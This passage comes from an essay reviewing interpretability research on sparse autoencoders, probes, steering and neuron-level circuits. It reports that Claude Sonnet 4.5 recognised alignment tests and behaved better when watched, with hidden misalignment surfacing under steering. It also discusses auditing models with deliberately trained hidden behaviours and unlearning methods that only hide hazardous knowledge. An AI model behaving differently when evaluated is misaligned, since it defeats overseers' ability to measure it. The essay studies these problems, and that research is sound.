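They asked how much a researcher who already has ordinary methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, chose the one with the best validation score, and recorded its test score. They then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the candidates. Choosing by validation score prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average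 test score fell slightly because some of those probes did worse on the test data than their validation scores had suggested.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most when good data are hard to get. They tested probes with as few as two training examples, with classes split as unevenly as 5% to 95%, and with up to half of the training labels randomly flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. Plain logistic regression also beat them overall on eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples.

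One of these eight tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French test sentences. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent was closer to a detector for the English words than for the concept of a living room, though someone who had seen only its English examples might have confused the two.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak comparison can produce one. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baseline probes a better way of combining tokens too.

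Simpler methods could also find dataset flaws. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, one SAE latent separated the two fairly well but fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The team could probably have found its question-mark problem this way, without an SAE. However, an SAE can separate several patterns that a single probe would mix together, and ready-made descriptions of its latents save work.

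### Unlearning, steering and the faults of SAEs

Probing uses a model's activations without changing them. SAEs might still have been good for controlling a model, and two other studies tested this.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from small Gemma models. Setting the relevant latents to zero had no useful effect, so the researchers set them to negative values whenever the latents fired. Changing a single latent this way could remove some knowledge with few side effects. Removing more required changing several latents at once, which damaged other abilities as much as an existing finetuning method did, or more. Not everyone accepts this conclusion, and a later paper is titled *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

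Steering means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, for example to make it bring baseball into every answer. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they were fluent, followed the user's instruction and included the concept, using a formula that gives extra weight to low scores on any of the three. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and SAEs scored 0.165. Linear probes scored 0.098, so the direction that best detects a concept is not necessarily good for producing it.

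The choice of latents partly explains the SAEs' poor result. In the same benchmark's detection task, SAEs had an AUC of 0.695 when Wu and colleagues relied on existing descriptions of the latents, but 0.917 when they chose latents using labelled examples. Choosing latents this way did not by itself improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also used labelled data, and kept only latents with a strong effect on the model's output. Their SAEs steered nearly as well as a standard finetuning method, but less well than prompting. This weakens the case that SAE latents are useless for steering, but the method requires labels, and one attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need them.

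Researchers had meanwhile found faults in the latents themselves. One is feature absorption, which results from the penalty on active latents. Suppose a model represents a dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. An SAE with a latent for each direction would need two active latents to reconstruct a dog. Its loss is lower by $\lambda$ if the dog latent's direction includes both parts and the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs. The reconstruction is just as good, but anyone who uses the animal latent to find animals will miss every dog.

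In feature splitting, a latent in a small SAE breaks up into several more specialised ones in a larger SAE. This makes it hard to say which version, if either, matches a concept the model uses. SAEs also miss some features, and latents often fail to fire on text that fits their description. The L0 penalty controls how often latents fire on average, so a few can fire on more than 10% of tokens as long as others fire rarely, and these frequent latents are often hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues largely removed them by penalising frequent firing more heavily, but were unsure whether this fixed the problem or merely split each one into several latents that were just as hard to interpret.

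Later evidence makes it harder to treat these defects as minor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them, but a close variant of TopK found only 3 of the 3,200.

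Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal SAEs on real language models with versions whose latents' directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at editing facts. But "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a latent's direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favoured. When the directions were frozen, the variance that JumpReLU SAEs explained fell from 85% to 58%, and fact editing got worse. I therefore think the artificial data are the stronger evidence. Korznikov and colleagues described their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

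### The decision and Marks's objection

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results alone would not have justified the team's March 2025 decision to deprioritize basic research on SAEs. They also cited the studies of probing, unlearning and steering, and the rarity of clear successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

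They expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour and unfamiliar data, and did not claim that everyone should stop working on them. They also thought some faults might be fixable. Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the training loss, had already reduced absorption. They wanted researchers to study such faults instead of chasing slightly better reconstructions. Google later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

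Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing test did not measure what the team thought it did. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In Marks's view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, even a perfect SAE would fail the test. Another commenter argued that a model's own concept might differ slightly from what people call harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's concept would be working correctly but would still perform worse than a probe trained on people's labels.

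This is a good objection to using the sparse probes' scores to measure how well SAEs decompose activations, but it doesn't explain why dense probes do worse on reconstructed activations. A perfect SAE would reconstruct the activations exactly, so a dense probe would do as well on its output as on the original activations.

Nanda replied that the change of mind came from several failed applications, a growing list of faults and the narrowness of the successes, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing test. Nanda would have been content if SAEs had done almost as well as the probes. The size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. Either explanation counted against SAEs for practical purposes.

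Marks accepted much of this but thought that some of the evidence should lower people's hopes for interpretability as a whole. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so when it outperforms an SAE, the task may not have needed interpretability. Marks suggested that a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, removing latents related to gender without needing any examples labelled by gender. Marks admitted that the result was less impressive because deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks still thought the approach could matter where no such shortcut exists, but agreed that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate account of a model probably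 had "a big update to make".

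## The team's later approach and the renewed case for neurons

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to find the right unit of analysis before doing anything else. It recommended starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and using the simplest method that works, whichever parts of the model that involves. Near-complete explanations of a network still seemed a long way from being achievable, while partial ones had already been useful. The team still saw some value in ambitious reverse-engineering and did not want everyone to stop working on it.

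### Choosing the problem before the unit

The hard part of following this advice is knowing whether a project is making progress. Google DeepMind's researchers call the real goal the North Star, and they measure progress towards it with a proxy task, which is objective and gives them feedback. A proxy task is useful only if success on it would make them more confident that they were nearing the goal.

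Much of the team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 had failed that test. It had compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody expected one, and nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller error would be. The team thought it had learned far more from the experiment on harmful requests, where it made a falsifiable prediction that turned out to be wrong.

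Google DeepMind calls the second half of the advice method minimalism. Researchers first try prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design a new method only if these fail. Curiosity-driven projects are still welcome, but they have a time limit and end with a proxy task to check the result.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025)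 stressed that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. Steering also didn't require an account of how Sonnet recognises a test.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that great discoveries rarely come from this kind of planning, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories before they had them. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress is incremental. The team's process leaves room for curiosity, but the objection has some merit because a proxy task can reward only what somebody already knows how to measure.

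Google's release of Gemma Scope 2, a new set of tools for the Gemma 3 models, is consistent with the team's March 2025 decision, which concerned basic research into better SAEs. The team said then that existing SAEs would stay useful for exploring unfamiliar behavior. Publishing trained SAEs serves that purpose because outsiders can study a model's internals without paying for the training, and it doesn't require anyone to accept that latents are the right unit.

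Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the past year, it had turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another was a series of incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, in which investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

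Neither team's approach rules out using neurons. Method minimalism gives a reason to try them early, since they are already part of the model and need neither a second network nor labelled data. Several 2026 studies argue that researchers dismissed neurons too soon.

### Circuits built from neurons

In their ICML paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for one narrow task. They used a subject-verb agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used in work on SAEs. Llama 3.1 8B is given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer the correct verb form, here "have" rather than "has". The score $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two forms.

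To test a proposed circuit $C$, the researchers replaced everything of the same kind outside it with its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit set to its average value. If the whole model scores 5, the averaged model 1 and the circuit 4.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also calculated this figure with only the circuit's units averaged and the rest kept. They call the result completeness, and for a good circuit it is close to 0 because nothing outside the circuit can perform the task.

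Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE latents on such tests. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the comparisons treating each entry of the MLP layer's output vector as a neuron, when the neurons' contributions are already added together in that vector. Suppose one neuron fires with activation 1 and has the output direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A researcher who records activations needs only one number to preserve the neuron's effect, while one who records the output needs all four. The individual entries of the output vector, like those of the residual stream, have no special status, whereas the neurons do. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

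SAE latents still had a slight lead, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed how they chose the neurons. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by moving its activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the real one, and averaging its effect on the score along the way. This is slow and noisy in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, holds the model's non-linear operations fixed at the values they take on the real sentence, so it needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice. The researchers scored every circuit on the original model, so the simplification affected only the choice of neurons. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope SAEs supported the same conclusion.

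These are small numbers for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. But the score measures only the choice between two verb forms, and the 200 neurons don't explain how Llama predicts that a verb should come next. A small circuit may also be hard to understand. The paper's other experiment is more informative about this. It used questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, such as finding the state, and could change the answer by steering them.

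Another advantage of neurons is that a circuit built from them has no reconstruction error within the MLP layers. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a circuit of latents either leaves out part of what the model computes or includes it as an error term that nobody can interpret.

### How many jobs a neuron has

Two pieces from Goodfire, an interpretability company, address whether neurons are readable. In October 2026 Cammarata reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The results were similar in models with trillions of parameters.

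The share of neurons with one job depends on how "one job" is defined. One neuron in the audits fires most strongly on the *Titanic*, and more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata acknowledges that whether this is one job or several depends on how weak an activation still counts and how closely related two subjects must be. Cammarata's earlier project found 1.7% in 2023, but it used a different model, different tools and a different standard, so the jump to 90% does not measure how much neurons themselves have improved.

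Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron builds on what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. A researcher could find a connection between any two things in hindsight, but watching how a neuron develops during training reduces that risk somewhat.

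Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons represents unrelated features with the same ones, so smaller networks should be harder to interpret. Cammarata trained an improved version of the image classifier InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found it broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had several specialised ones. This is evidence against superposition as an account of that network, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle far more rare and specific facts than an image classifier.

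In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more systematically. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the firings into "modes" with similar causes and effects. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their influence. Some were genuinely polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

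AI agents then wrote a plain-language description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested what the descriptions could predict. Given only the description, a language model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

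All this applies mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues justify setting weaker activations aside by pointing out that ablating them raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), examined how far that result extends by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell as models grew, but the number rose.

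| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because their Qwen model is a mixture of experts. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One further expert is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai put the share at 18% under the original rule, or 12% if the neurons to keep are chosen from all the active ones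 together.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so if those tokens are already alike, each neuron will seem selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm and got neurons that looked almost as selective. They had not yet repeated this on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

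These counts, compared with the 200 neurons for verb agreement, suggest that sparsity holds for single decisions but not for whole predictions. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a clear description, a full account of one token would still involve about 286,000 of them. This is a reason not to expect a list of readable parts to be an explanation anyone can follow. It doesn't favor SAE latents, which have the same problem to the extent that they reconstruct activations badly.

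### Readable facts and the athlete study

In most earlier work, researchers judged a neuron by the text that makes it fire. In the first of their two posts from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, also looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The two topics have nothing obvious in common, and the automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include a name.

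Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read these contributions. For many token positions, it calculates how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer would affect the model's later output, then averages the results into one linear map for that layer. The map turns a neuron's output direction into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This consistency is needed to compare neurons from different layers without first translating between the layers.

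The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements from some token positions corrupt the lens's average, and they describe an improved version that mostly discards those measurements. Besides using the lens's readings, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see whether the model behaved as expected.

Shone and Dunlap's third finding concerns facts. They cite the 2023 athlete study as one of the reasons researchers had turned away from neurons, and they agree with its basic observation that the memory of a fact is spread across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. However, they report that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the memory is still readable.

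The athlete study had a different goal, which was to explain how the model looks up facts from a name. Finding a dozen neurons that add basketball, Chicago and so on for "Michael Jordan" doesn't explain how the weights make them fire for that name and not for Tim Jordan. Nanda and colleagues could interpret their baseball neuron, at least on athletes, but they couldn't explain the lookup.

The two results can both be right, in part because the studies examined different models and different stages of processing. The "John" neuron is near the end of Llama's 32 layers, where the model is computing its next-word prediction, while the athlete lookup happens in Pythia's early layers, before the model uses the answer.

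The newer work gives some reason to doubt the 2023 argument that the intermediate steps of pure memorisation can only be arbitrary mixtures. If the neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly represent related concepts, then either recall in Llama is not much like pure memorisation, or the arbitrary part lies in the weights that determine when each neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap's readings of what neurons add don't distinguish between these possibilities.

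### Detection, steering and unfamiliar prompts

In the second post, Shone and Dunlap use neurons for the kind of task on which SAEs had disappointed Google DeepMind. They chose neurons by their descriptions, top-activating passages and J-lens readings, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. On this task, then, neurons have the same weakness as SAE latents, and a probe is still the better choice for a researcher with good labels. Neurons are more attractive when there are no labels, and unlike SAEs they need no extra training.

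Neurons' output directions, used as steering vectors, worked about as well as trained methods. That may be a modest achievement, because prompting easily beat the trained steering vectors in Wu and colleagues' AxBench.

Treating a neuron as a fixed vector that the context scales also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered well alone but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so ordinary neurons may never behave this way. Still, the result means that researchers need to check their interpretation of a neuron's direction at the strengths at which the neuron actually fires, and the same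 applies to probes and SAE latents.

Some evidence from vision models also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so the result is weak evidence about current language models, but it does show that readable neurons are not a general property of neural networks.

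*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous critique of the Goodfire work, argues that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the texts researchers use. People want interpretability mostly for situations nobody foresaw, where a description that fits ordinary documents may fail. The critique proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, unusual tokens that disrupt models, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. It adds that researchers should learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

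The concern is reasonable, and the SAE latent that recognised "living room" only in English is an example. Shone and Dunlap's work on finetuned models comes closest to meeting the critic's last demand. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that other researchers had deliberately trained into the model. They also examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.
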